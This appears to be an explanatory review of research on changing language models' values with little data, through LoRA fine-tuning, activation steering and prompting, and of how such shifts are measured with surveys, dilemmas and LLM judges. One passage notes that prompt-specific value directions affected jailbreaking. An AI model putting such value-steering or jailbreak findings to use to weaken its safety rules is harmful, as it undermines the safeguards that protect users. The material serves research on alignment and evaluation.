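# Shifting a language model's values with little training data, and how reliably the shift carries over

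## What it means to change a language model's values

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. When people ask it for advice or a moral opinion, its answers tend to favour some considerations over others, such as caution over novelty or other people's welfare over personal success. Researchers call these tendencies the model's values. Developers shape them during training with a great deal of data. In a growing body of work, researchers change them afterwards with much less data, either by training the model a little further or by altering its internal calculations while it runs.

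One case in *Survey-to-Behavior* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) comes from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their quarrels. The writer, who had only recently got out of debt, refused a close friend a large loan to pay her bills. The friend was upset and called this a failure of friendship. The paper tags the case with the value of personal security. A model that gives security a high weight should answer that the refusal was reasonable because it protected the writer's own stability. If that weight is lowered, the same model should lean towards putting a friend in need before financial caution.

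Those are the expected verdicts. What Nie and colleagues measured was the probability a model assigned to each of three fixed verdicts (in the wrong, not in the wrong, neutral), with and without the lowered weight, over 500 dilemmas that turn on security. All three of their models moved in the expected direction, by very different amounts. On a score where a complete reversal from certainty to certainty would count as 200 points, Qwen3 8B moved by about 61, LLaMA3.1 8B by 12 and Falcon3 7B by 11. (The figure in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.)

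Free-form answers can change too. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, asked a model whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of more personal ones. The unmodified model called this "a personal decision" and began listing pros and cons. When the researchers strengthened the value of tradition inside the model, it described such holidays as "a source of joy and connection" that people should honour and keep sharing.

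### What counts as a value

The term "values" comes from psychology, where Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines them as "desirable, trans-situational goals, varying in importance", which guide people's lives. Two parts of this definition carry over to a language model fairly well. "Trans-situational" means that a model's preference for savings accounts is evidence of a value only if the concern behind it also turns up in answers about jobs, travel and health. "Varying in importance" means that the ranking of values matters. Most actions serve one value and work against another, and Schwartz (2022) holds that the trade-off among competing values guides behaviour. Schwartz also treats values as beliefs bound up with emotion, which carries over badly to a language model, or at least nobody knows how to check whether it applies.

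For a language model, a value is a stable priority visible in its outputs. This definition leaves open whether a model holds values the way a person does. A model's value profile is its set of scores across a list of values, recorded before and after an intervention to show what changed.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that models do have values, defined as a latent and stable structure of preferences that shows in judgements across many contexts. Zhang and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the results in the same ten-value space as about 95,000 human survey respondents. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range. This is good evidence of regularity but weaker evidence of values in the full human sense, since training that rewards one agreeable manner of answering would produce much the same cluster. Zhang and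 colleagues also attribute the pattern to current training practice.

They also report that in an emoji-prediction task, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions over five runs, even at a setting meant to keep randomness low. Predicting emojis is a poor test of values, but because answers can vary this much between runs, one answer before an intervention and one after it prove very little. Jin and colleagues are more skeptical than Zhang and colleagues, and hold that most existing models lack consistent values. An experimenter can measure whether a priority has shifted without settling this disagreement, as long as the measurement covers enough questions.

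### The Schwartz circle

Most of this research uses the ten values in Schwartz's theory. The list below follows their order around a circle, so the last value, universalism, is next to the first.

| Value | What it aims at | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
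| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
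| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The closer two values are on the circle, the more similar the motives behind them. Someone who pursues achievement will often gain power too, but may well act against benevolence by neglecting a friend who needs help. Openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. Schwartz reports support for this structure in samples from 67 nations. People rank the values very differently, but the pattern of which values fit together and which conflict stays roughly the same.

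The circle of values is a continuum, so it can be divided into more or fewer than ten values. *Whose Values?* (2025) repeats a comparison with the colour wheel, which can also be divided into more or fewer named parts. A refined version of the theory has 19 values, and *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses 20, adding objectivity. So "security" in one study can correspond to two values, personal and societal security, in another.

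If models resemble people, the circle implies that lowering security should also tend to lower conformity and tradition, and to raise stimulation and self-direction. But models may not resemble people in this way. Jin and colleagues, for instance, found that security and self-direction had similar internal representations in Llama-2-7b-chat, although the theory puts them in opposing groups.

### Changing the weights

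A model's parameters, or weights, start out random. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, cautious or reckless. Post-training then narrows this range so that the model behaves like an assistant. Developers usually train it first on examples of good answers, then on comparisons between better and worse ones. The same two kinds of training, on a smaller scale, can later change one of the model's values.

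Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on the examples, each of which pairs an input x with a desired output y. Training adjusts the weights to make every token of y more probable given x and the tokens before it, by reducing the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) over the output. The output can be as short as a number. For example, to make models value security less, Nie and colleagues trained them to give low numerical ratings to statements that endorse it.

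Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the comparisons. For one input there are two answers, a chosen one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and training reduces

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training started, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the new model back. The formula looks worse than it is. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability, relative to the frozen copy, faster than the rejected one does. To lower a value by this route, one pairs a sentence that affirms it with a sentence that opposes it, and marks the opposing sentence as chosen.

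LoRA is a way to do either kind of training with fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to some of them. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA (omitting a scaling constant), where B and A are two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts nearly 17 million numbers. If B and A have a width, or rank, of 8, as in the fine-tuning baseline of Jin and colleagues, LoRA trains about 65,000. Nie and colleagues used a rank of 256, or about two million numbers, an eighth as many as full fine-tuning. "Light" fine-tuning can therefore vary widely in how many numbers it trains.

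### Changing the activations, or only the prompt

A model's activations are the internal numbers it computes as it processes a text, and they vary with the text even when the model's weights are fixed. Each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream, which contains a few thousand numbers in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from the list and adds it back in. The final list determines the probabilities for the next token.

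Activation steering edits the stream on its way up. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, give the usual rule:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the value vector, and α is the steering strength. For example, using three numbers per vector instead of several thousand, if h is (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), v is (0.1, 0.4, −0.2) and α is 2, the next layer receives (0.4, −0.2, 0.1). A negative α pushes away from the value. Researchers typically obtain v by comparing a model's activations on texts that express the value with those on texts that do not. The method depends on the model representing a concept like security as a direction in this space, an assumption that seems to hold well enough for many concepts.

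Strengths are harder to compare across studies than the rule suggests. Jin and colleagues scale each value vector to length one, whereas Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, define theirs as a difference between two averages, which can have any length. An α of 4 may therefore make a small change in one set-up and a large one in another.

Steering does not change the weights, so setting α to zero restores the original model. But steering requires access to the activations, and LoRA to the weights, which helps explain why most of the evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download.

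Prompting a model to adopt a value doesn't change its weights or edit its activations directly. The activations change only because the model has more text to process. For example, Han and colleagues use an instruction that tells the model it values stimulation and then defines the term. The effect lasts as long as the instruction remains in the conversation, where other instructions can compete with it. Mittal and colleagues note that prompting a model to follow certain values doesn't guarantee that it will.

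There also seems to be a difference inside the model. Han and colleagues compared how models express values with and without an explicit instruction, mainly in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and in Llama-3.1-8B. The internal directions for the two kinds of expression overlapped only partly. The part specific to prompting made the models more obedient to instructions in general, and even affected jailbreaking, the practice of talking a model out of its safety rules. So a model told to value security is probably in a different state from one trained to value it more, even where the two give similar answers.

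### How little data is little

Post-training commonly uses tens of thousands of preference pairs. Jin and colleagues found that 100 contrast pairs were enough for one value vector. Each contrast pair is two texts meant to differ only in whether they express the value. GPT-4o wrote the pairs, and finding a vector took less than about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. But when they kept only 80% of the pairs for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the success rate of steering fell by roughly 13% to 40% for achievement and power, though steering worked as well as before for hedonism and stimulation.

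The fine-tuning study by Nie and colleagues started from 594 survey statements and combined them with differently worded rating questions to make 16,000 training prompts. The training data was therefore small in variety of content rather than in number of examples. Some work on value vectors starts from a larger set. Han and colleagues, for example, drew theirs from responses to 26,334 real user queries. Small sets may suffice because pretraining has already given the model some representation of values such as security or tradition, and the intervention only has to change how much they count.

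### Three separate questions

The target value is the one the intervention is meant to raise or lower. A fair test of whether it moved uses new questions of the same kind as those in the training data, because a model that has only memorised its answers has not changed its priorities.

An intended shift in values transfers when it also appears in tasks or inputs unlike those that produced it, as when training on survey ratings changes a model's verdicts about a loan. Success on the survey doesn't guarantee transfer. When Nie and colleagues lowered conformity in three models, all three rated unseen conformity statements lower, but their verdicts on conformity dilemmas did not move in the expected direction.

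Spillover, a change in values other than the target, is not always a fault. Abootorabi and colleagues, whose main comparisons use Qwen3.5-9B, found that some steering methods raise compatible values along with the target and lower opposing ones, as one would expect from the circle of values. But someone who only wanted less timid financial advice might still object if the model also gave less weight to social rules.

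A side effect is an unintended change in a model's safety, flattery, fluency or ability, rather than in the values it expresses. Some side effects are easy to spot. In the holiday example, an older steering method pushed the answer towards tradition but also made the model write "holays". Others can be mistaken for success. If a model starts to answer "1" to every rating question, its security score will show a large drop, and you can only tell from its scores on the other values that it has stopped distinguishing between them.

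## How a model's values are measured before and after a change

Researchers measure a change in a model's values by scoring the model on a set of values before and after an intervention and taking the difference. They get the scores in five main ways: survey ratings, forced choices between two actions, verdicts on real dilemmas, choices in text games, and free-form answers that a second language model labels. These tests often give different results for the same model, so a reported shift is hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

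### Survey ratings

The usual survey for Schwartz's values is the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to them. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) gave people the 57-item version, which covers 19 values. They averaged each person's ratings for each value, then adjusted the scores for that person's overall average. The adjustment matters because someone who rates every item 5 has shown no priorities.

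Nie and colleagues used their own survey statements and asked models to rate, with a single whole number, how much each statement motivates the model's actions. They took the most common rating across different wordings of the question as the baseline. After training, they reported the average fall in ratings for the target value and the average change, in either direction, for the other nine values.

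The ratings can be very unstable. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a 40-item version of the questionnaire ten times with identical wording. They did the same with 1,613 choices between two actions, and had the models answer the survey items in free text. The table gives the share of questions on which a model's answer varied across the ten runs.

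| Model | Survey rating | Choice between two actions | Free-text stance on survey items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% | 62% |

The survey column is a strict measure, since a single 4 instead of a 5 in ten runs counts as a change, and six options leave more room for change than two. But even Mistral-7B, which never changed a rating when the wording stayed the same, gave its original rating only 20.5% of the time after small changes to the prompt, compared with about 17% for random picks. Repeating a question in the same wording is therefore a poor check on its own.

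Models can also often recognize what a survey item tests. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked seven models whether a given text measured a given value. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed cases and false alarms. The models averaged 0.69 on the 40-item survey and 0.09 on realistic replies to users' questions.

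Song and colleagues then compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions. On the original survey, the value an item tests explained 42% of the variation in ratings before post-training and 61% after it. When they reworded the items to make the value less obvious, the figure was about 45% both before and after. Post-training seems to have taught the models, at least in part, how to answer questions they can recognise. Training a model on survey items could do the same, and the model might learn to rate statements about security as a 1 without giving security any less weight elsewhere.

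### Forced choice between two actions

In a forced-choice test, the model reads a scenario and picks one of two actions, each of which serves a different value. The researcher counts how often the model favors each value, and can use these results to rank the values with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. This has an advantage over a survey because the model can't rate every value highly.

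The order of the options can distort the measurement. Llama-3-8B favoured whichever option came second. When Du and colleagues shuffled the order, its choice of action matched the original in only 44.6% of scenarios, which is below the 50% expected by chance. If an experimenter tests only one order, an intervention that weakens this bias will look like a change in values.

A forced choice also hides indifference, because a strong preference and a near tie produce the same answer. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked which of two values mattered more. The models chose one of these answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons. Under a forced choice, a very small intervention could flip many answers in a model that was already nearly indifferent.

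### Verdicts on real dilemmas

For the Reddit quarrels, Nie and colleagues rescale a model's probabilities for the three fixed verdicts to add up to one, then summarise how probability shifts between verdicts in a single score, Probability Gain. They chose probabilities because one value rarely settles a quarrel by itself, so giving it less weight should shift probability towards a different verdict more often than it changes the model's final choice. The score can therefore be positive even if no verdict changed.

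GPT-4o labelled each post with the value its verdict depends on, and with the verdicts expected from a person who cares a lot about that value and from one who cares little. Two people checked 290 posts and on average rated the choice of value 4.1 out of 5 for reasonableness and the choice of verdicts 4.4. But more than one value can reasonably fit a post. Giving less weight to security and giving more weight to a friend's welfare should both move a model towards the same verdict on the refused loan, so the test can't tell these changes apart. Coverage is also uneven, with 500 posts about security, 95 about achievement, and too few about stimulation, hedonism or tradition for the main results.

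Song and colleagues also used probabilities, but for whole replies. They took 104 real queries, each with five prewritten replies, and measured how probable each reply was under the model. To label the replies, 681 people filled in a values survey and rated how close each reply was to their own thinking. If people who scored high on a value tended to identify with a reply, the reply counted as expressing that value. The labels therefore don't depend on a language model's judgment of what a text expresses. A model might never write any of the five replies, but this does not invalidate the measure. When Song and colleagues mixed the five with ten replies that the model had written itself, the most probable of the five typically ranked fourth out of fifteen.

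### Choices in text games

MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of text games in which a model picks from a list of actions at each step. The model is instructed to complete achievements and collect points. The benchmark records its points and totals for power-seeking, harm to others and ethical violations. Because each game involves a series of choices, it comes closer to measuring sustained behaviour than a single verdict does.

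The game's totals are hard to match to the values. The survey statements Nie and colleagues used for power are mostly about legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, while the game counts power-seeking and its harmful side effects. After they trained models to value power less, the game's power total rose for LLaMA3.1 8B, stayed the same for Qwen3 8B and fell for Falcon3 7B. The training may have failed to transfer, or the game may measure something else, and these results don't show which. The match is closer for achievement, but a model that has become worse at playing will look like one that cares less about winning.

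### Free text labelled by a language model

Free-form answers are closest to how people use chatbots, but they have to be converted into numbers, usually by an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's answers). Poole and Jahanbakhsh had GPT-4o-mini rate each answer from 1 to 6 on all 19 values. They instructed the judge to ignore the names of values and rate only what the answer recommends and why, because otherwise an answer could score higher on benevolence just for using the word.

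Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, used a small Mistral model as a judge and had it name whatever values it found in each text, without a fixed list. They scored each value by how often it came up across 6,360 answers. To check the labels, they showed people 100 texts for each of 15 values, with three people per text. At least one of the three picked the judge's value in about 77% of cases, ranging from 99% for violence to 38% for empathy. Arora and colleagues think that people expect empathy from every chatbot and mark it only when an answer is unusually empathetic. On 46% of the texts, there was no label that all three people chose. The check covered only texts in which the judge had found the value, so it doesn't measure how often the judge missed a value.

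Free-text answers can also be the least repeatable. Mistral-7B's survey ratings were perfectly stable, but when it answered the same items in its own words, it took a consistent stance on only 10% of them, partly because some answers repeated the question without taking a side.

### The value–action gap

The mismatch between the values people profess and how they act is called the value–action gap. Economists make a related distinction between stated preferences (what someone claims to prefer) and revealed preferences (what they choose in a concrete situation). *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models.

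*Mind the Value-Action Gap*, by Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), is the main study of the gap in language models. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health, work and religion, to get 132 scenarios, and paired each scenario with 56 specific values from Schwartz's work. For each pair, a language model wrote one action that agrees with the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 14,784. Human annotators from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 actions and judged 88% to be correct.

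Seven models then did two separate tasks. In one they stated how far they agreed with a value in a given scenario, and in the other they chose between the two actions. Shen and colleagues used eight versions of the prompt for each task, averaged the answers, reduced them to "agree" or "disagree", and compared the results from the two tasks. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Only one of them is in the size range of most work on changing values.

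Shen and colleagues' main measure of agreement between the tasks, again an F1 score, ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. The scores are low even though only 14% to 19% of the 7,392 pairs of answers conflicted, because F1 counts only matching "disagree" answers as hits, and 70% to 80% of answers were "agree". Suppose a model agrees in both tasks on 75 pairs out of 100, disagrees in both on 9 and gives conflicting answers on 16. Its answers match 84% of the time, but its F1 is 18/(18 + 16), or 0.53. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance.

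The match rate makes the models look more consistent than they are. If the answers to the two tasks were unrelated and 70% to 80% of the answers to each were "agree", they would still match 58% to 68% of the time by chance. So stated values give some information about choices in these scenarios, but far too little to predict each one.

Some of the conflicts may also come from how a value is defined. In one scenario about work in India, a model rejected "social power" but then chose an action that involved making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and holding people to deadlines, which many people would call management rather than social power. The size of the gap also varied with the setting. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines.

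Mahajan and colleagues found that the gap between the values a model states and the values it acts on depends on whether the model can decline to choose. They ranked 16 values twice, once by the preferences models stated in the abstract and once by the choices they made in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between the rankings was about 0.2 when the model had to choose in both parts. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline to state a preference, which left only its stronger preferences in the stated ranking. When models could also decline in the dilemmas, the correlation dropped to zero or below for many of them because so few decisive answers remained.

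Song and colleagues found a wider gap between survey answers and realistic replies in eight open-weight models of 4 to 235 billion parameters. Two versions of the values survey gave similar rankings of the ten values, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation between the 40-item survey and the probabilities of realistic replies was only 0.31, ranging from −0.08 for Qwen3-30B to 0.72 for Qwen2.5-72B.

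In another experiment, they told seven models to answer as, for example, an elderly or a right-wing person. The survey scores mostly moved in the same direction as those of real people in these groups, with an average similarity of 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. The similarity was −0.03 for the reply probabilities. An intervention can therefore shift a model's survey scores in a convincing, human-looking way without a corresponding shift in the replies the model is likely to give.

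### Whether models have consistent values at all

An intervention may have nothing to shift if a model has no consistent values. Zhang and colleagues think models do have consistent values, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next but stay around a stable centre. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less around this centre than the people of any country in their data. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) collects more than 1.2 million choices by five models in five deployment contexts, and reports that the models' overall ranking of 50 outcomes stayed mostly the same. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares models' decisions on everyday dilemmas with and without the underlying values spelled out. The two sets of decisions generally matched more often after alignment training, though not for Llama3-8B, and typically matched more often in larger models.

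There is a good deal of evidence against this, some of it from the same work. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, the rate at which models would trade one outcome for another changed by large factors between contexts, and their rankings of countries also changed. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Rozen and colleagues in which how consistent the values appeared depended strongly on how the researchers elicited them. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) concludes that models' descriptions of themselves can't predict what they do in concrete situations.

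*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tests whether questionnaires fail because they use human categories that don't fit language models. Its questionnaire instead covers traits derived from how models behave. The models' self-descriptions still failed to track their behaviour, except on verbosity.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a model's survey answers might agree with its behaviour. A stable state of the model may shape both, or the survey answers may still be in the conversation and prime the model to act in keeping with them. Running the survey and the behavioural test in separate conversations rules out priming.

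Models' broad rankings of values seem fairly stable within one test format, but the strength of a priority and whether it appears in another format seem much less stable. A before-and-after comparison on a single test is therefore reasonable if the unmodified model's average score is nearly the same when the test is run twice, though a shift on that test is weak evidence of a shift on others. It also helps to control for the training itself, as Nie and colleagues did by training one copy of each model on the same survey questions with the original ratings and comparing the altered models with this copy.

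### Surveys made for people

Arora and colleagues object to using human values surveys on chatbots because such surveys presume an agent with coherent preferences about the state of the world. They give the example of a statement about enjoying life's pleasures and wanting to be spoiled, where it's unclear what a model's agreement would mean. They add that the values in these surveys are hard to interpret and to express in a conversation. They prefer to define a model's values as traits that show in its text, such as honesty, curiosity or empathy.

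The best argument for the surveys is that people's survey profiles predict which replies they identify with. Song and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the surveys, found that this held for people whose data they had not used to work out which replies go with which values. A shared scale also allows comparisons that custom labels do not. Zhang and colleagues could place models among human survey respondents, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh could score answers against the profiles of real individuals. Schwartz's theory also arranges his values in a circle that shows which should rise or fall together, and it makes no such predictions for a custom label like "clarity".

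Validating a survey on people does not make it valid for a model, as the correlation of 0.31 shows. Surveys are a reasonable way to check whether an intervention had any effect and to compare studies, but on their own they are poor evidence of how the model will answer its users.

### What rater noise means for small shifts

Automatic raters agree with people only moderately. Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared 3,060 human ratings with an automatic rater's ratings of the same answers and found a correlation of 0.48, which means the automatic ratings account for about 23% of the variation in the human ones. Some of the remaining variation comes from disagreement between people.

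Mittal and colleagues measured that disagreement. Their judge decides whether a response complies with a given workplace value, violates it or doesn't address it, and two people labelled 248 cases in the same way. The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. The two people agreed on 76.6% of labels. But because about 80% of all labels were "complies", they would have agreed on roughly 69% by chance, and kappa was only 0.25. The judge's kappa was 0.40 with one person and 0.43 with the other. It would be a mistake to conclude that the judge is better than a person, since the 95% intervals overlap widely (0.11 to 0.40 for the two people, 0.17 to 0.60 and 0.27 to 0.55 for the judge). A more modest reading is that people don't agree well enough on what counts as following a value to provide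 a firm standard for the judge.

Random errors of this kind matter less when a study averages over many answers. Mittal and colleagues used 800 scenarios, but at pass rates of around 65%, the choice of scenarios alone still gives each score a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Adding steering to a prompt raised compliance by 2.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.1 points for Mistral-7B, and neither gain was statistically significant.

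A judge that is always too strict or too lenient does less harm, because much of the bias cancels when one score is subtracted from another. A second judge scored the unmodified models' answers 16 to 17 points lower than the first did, so absolute scores from different judges can't be compared. But the two judges agreed on the direction and significance of all nine comparisons that Mittal and colleagues list. They agreed less on the size of the changes. One gain was 8.9 points with the first judge and 6.2 with the second.

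A judge's bias doesn't cancel out of a before-and-after comparison if it changes along with the model. If an intervention makes answers blunter or more emphatic, a judge may score the new style as a stronger value. An LLM judge may also share blind spots with the model it scores. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*, models' self-ratings for responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' scores but only 0.18 with people's scores, even though judges and people agreed fairly well with each other (0.59). Checking the questionnaire only against LLM judges would have made it look much more valid.

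Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked people to rate answers from models with and without a prompt naming the values to favour. The prompt raised the average rating for the target values from 4.44 to 4.62 on the six-point scale, a statistically significant difference. The same people gave an average of 3.2 to values that a separate classifier had marked as irrelevant to the scenario. A shift of this size can be real across hundreds of answers but too small for anyone to notice in a single one.

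## Fine-tuning on answers to a value survey

A survey that measures a model's values can also provide training data for changing them. Nie and colleagues took statements that Falcon3 7B, LLaMA3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B had already rated, replaced the ratings for one value with lower ones, and trained each model to give the new answers. They then tested whether the models also gave that value less weight when judging Reddit quarrels. The first version of their paper, *Survey-to-Behavior* (August 2025), uses 20 values. The later version, *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, uses Schwartz's ten, adds several experiments and draws more cautious conclusions.

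An earlier paper, *From Values to Opinions* (2023), describes training a LLaMA model towards a chosen value profile with survey-like questions and with arguments. On a values survey, training on the questions alone brought the model closer to the chosen profile than training on the arguments alone, and using both brought it closer still. Nie and colleagues use only the questions, and their model learns to produce only a number.

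### From 594 statements to 16,000 prompts

The statements are short first-person sentences. One for achievement describes someone "always eager to set high standards". A language model wrote them, instructed to describe concrete everyday actions, habits or decisions. Nie and colleagues put each of the 594 statements into about 27 differently worded rating questions to make the 16,000 prompts. The scale runs from 1 (the statement hardly ever motivates the model's actions) to 6 (it consistently does).

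To lower security, the researchers change the rating of every security statement to 1 and leave all other ratings at the baseline, the original model's own answers. If the original model gives a 5 to a statement about keeping savings and a 3 to one about dangerous sports, the training data pairs every wording of the savings statement with a 1 and the sports statement with a 3. The researchers train a separate set of LoRA weights, called an adapter, for each value. In the first version, training each adapter took about three hours on one data-centre graphics card.

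The unchanged ratings matter because a model trained only on 1s could fit the training data by answering 1 to everything. The control also matters. It is a copy of each model trained on the same prompts with every rating left at the baseline.

*From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows why such a control is useful. Adilazuarda and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for ten cultures on answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of social attitudes, then asked the models which sentences people in each culture would find offensive. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 23.8 to 27.2 out of 100, while the instruction-tuned version's fell from 30.0 to 28.0. The share of unusable answers fell in both, from about 20% to 15% in the pretrained model and from 21% to 11% in the instruction-tuned one. They conclude that the training made the models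 better at following instructions, and did not necessarily improve their understanding of cultural values. In Nie and colleagues' design, a gain from better instruction-following should also appear in the control, so it would mostly cancel out.

### Ratings of unseen statements

The training worked on the survey itself. In the later version, ratings of unseen statements about the target value fell by an average of 2.26 to 2.57 points, depending on the model. Ratings for the other values moved by 0.18 to 0.56 points on average, counting movement in either direction.

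These results show that the models learned more than a list of sentences. They show little beyond that, because the test used the same question wordings as the training. The other values moved little partly because the training data also specified answers for them.

Some ratings shifted much less than the average. The first version of the study split conformity into obeying rules and being considerate in personal relationships. Ratings for obeying rules fell by more than 2 points in all three models, but ratings for being considerate fell by 1.25 points in Qwen3, 0.44 in LLaMA3.1 and only 0.02 in Falcon3.

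### How Probability Gain works

For each Reddit dilemma, call the verdict that GPT-4o expected from someone who cares a lot about the value the high verdict, and the one it expected from someone who cares little the low verdict. To test transfer, Nie and colleagues add up the changes in probability between the control and the altered model, with a weight w for each verdict:

Probability Gain = 100 × Σ w(y) · [P_altered(y) − P_control(y)]

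The sum runs over the three verdicts y. The weight is +1 for the low verdict, −1 for the high verdict and +0.5 for the third. A stricter variant sets the third weight to 0.

Take the refused loan, where caring about security favours "not in the wrong", and suppose the models gave these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Verdict | Control | Security lowered | Change | Partial-credit weight | Strict weight |
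|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the wrong (high) | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −1 | −1 |
| Neutral | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 | +0.5 | 0 |
| In the wrong (low) | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +1 | +1 |

The gain is 100 × (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 35 points with partial credit and 100 × (0.20 + 0 + 0.10) = 30 points under the strict weighting. The altered model's most likely verdict is still "not in the wrong".

The name "strict" is a little misleading. Nie and colleagues describe this variant as rewarding only direct shifts from the high verdict to the low one, but the formula also rewards shifts from high to neutral. Moving 0.20 of probability from high to low gains 40 points under either weighting. Moving the same amount from high to neutral gains 20 points under the strict weighting and 30 under the main, partial-credit weighting. The strict weighting seems the more natural choice because it gives half the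 credit for going halfway, rather than three quarters.

### Which values transferred

The table gives the Probability Gain, with partial credit, for the seven values that had enough dilemmas. A positive number means the verdicts moved in the expected direction.

| Value lowered | Dilemmas | Falcon3 7B | LLaMA3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | 12.51 | 25.62 | 8.72 |
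| Achievement | 95 | 13.66 | 19.21 | 39.58 |
| Power | 243 | −0.87 | 7.43 | 5.35 |
| Security | 500 | 10.64 | 12.35 | 60.66 |
| Conformity | 500 | −3.58 | −2.39 | −3.04 |
| Benevolence | 500 | 3.48 | 9.04 | 13.98 |
| Universalism | 500 | 3.62 | 8.17 | 14.55 |
| Weighted average | 2,838 | 5.08 | 10.58 | 18.50 |

Five of the seven values moved in the intended direction in all three models, and all fifteen of those results are statistically significant. Most of the shifts are modest. A model can reach LLaMA's average of 10.58 by moving about 5 percentage points of probability from the high verdict to the low one.

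Qwen leads only because of the security dilemmas; without them, its average would be about 9.5, slightly below LLaMA's 10.2. The bottom row is therefore not a ranking of how easy the models are to change. Qwen responded very strongly on two values, while LLaMA responded more evenly across several.

The overall results are similar under the strict weighting. Across all ten values, including the three with few dilemmas, the averages are 6.13 for Falcon, 9.74 for LLaMA and 18.93 for Qwen. But some of Falcon's results for single values depend on the weighting. Its gain for universalism falls to 0.91 and is no longer significant, while power rises from −0.87 to 4.32 and conformity turns slightly positive, at 1.69. Much of the change in Falcon was movement into or out of the neutral verdict, and how much that should count is a matter of judgement.

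In the row for power, almost nine tenths of the dilemmas appear to be about reputation, which is rather different from what most people mean by power. The first version had 16 dilemmas about dominance, 12 about wealth and 215 about "face", meaning reputation and the avoidance of shame. These add up to exactly the 243 dilemmas about power in the later version.

These results all depend on GPT-4o's labels, which Nie and colleagues treat as a proxy, not as the moral truth. The posts also come from a site whose users are disproportionately young, white, male and liberal.

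The models also give only verdicts, without explanations or advice, so a large gain could come from something cruder than a changed priority. If "in the wrong" is the low verdict for most security posts, as it is for the refused loan, a model that had simply become harsher would gain on nearly all of them. Scoring the security-lowered model on dilemmas about other values would help show whether it had changed its priority or only become harsher.

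### Why conformity failed, and what wording has to do with it

After the training, the models leaned slightly more towards the verdicts of someone who cares about conformity, the opposite of the intended shift. The significance tests were one-sided and checked only whether each gain was above zero. For conformity, the p-values were 0.99 or higher in all three models, so a test in the other direction would have found this shift significant.

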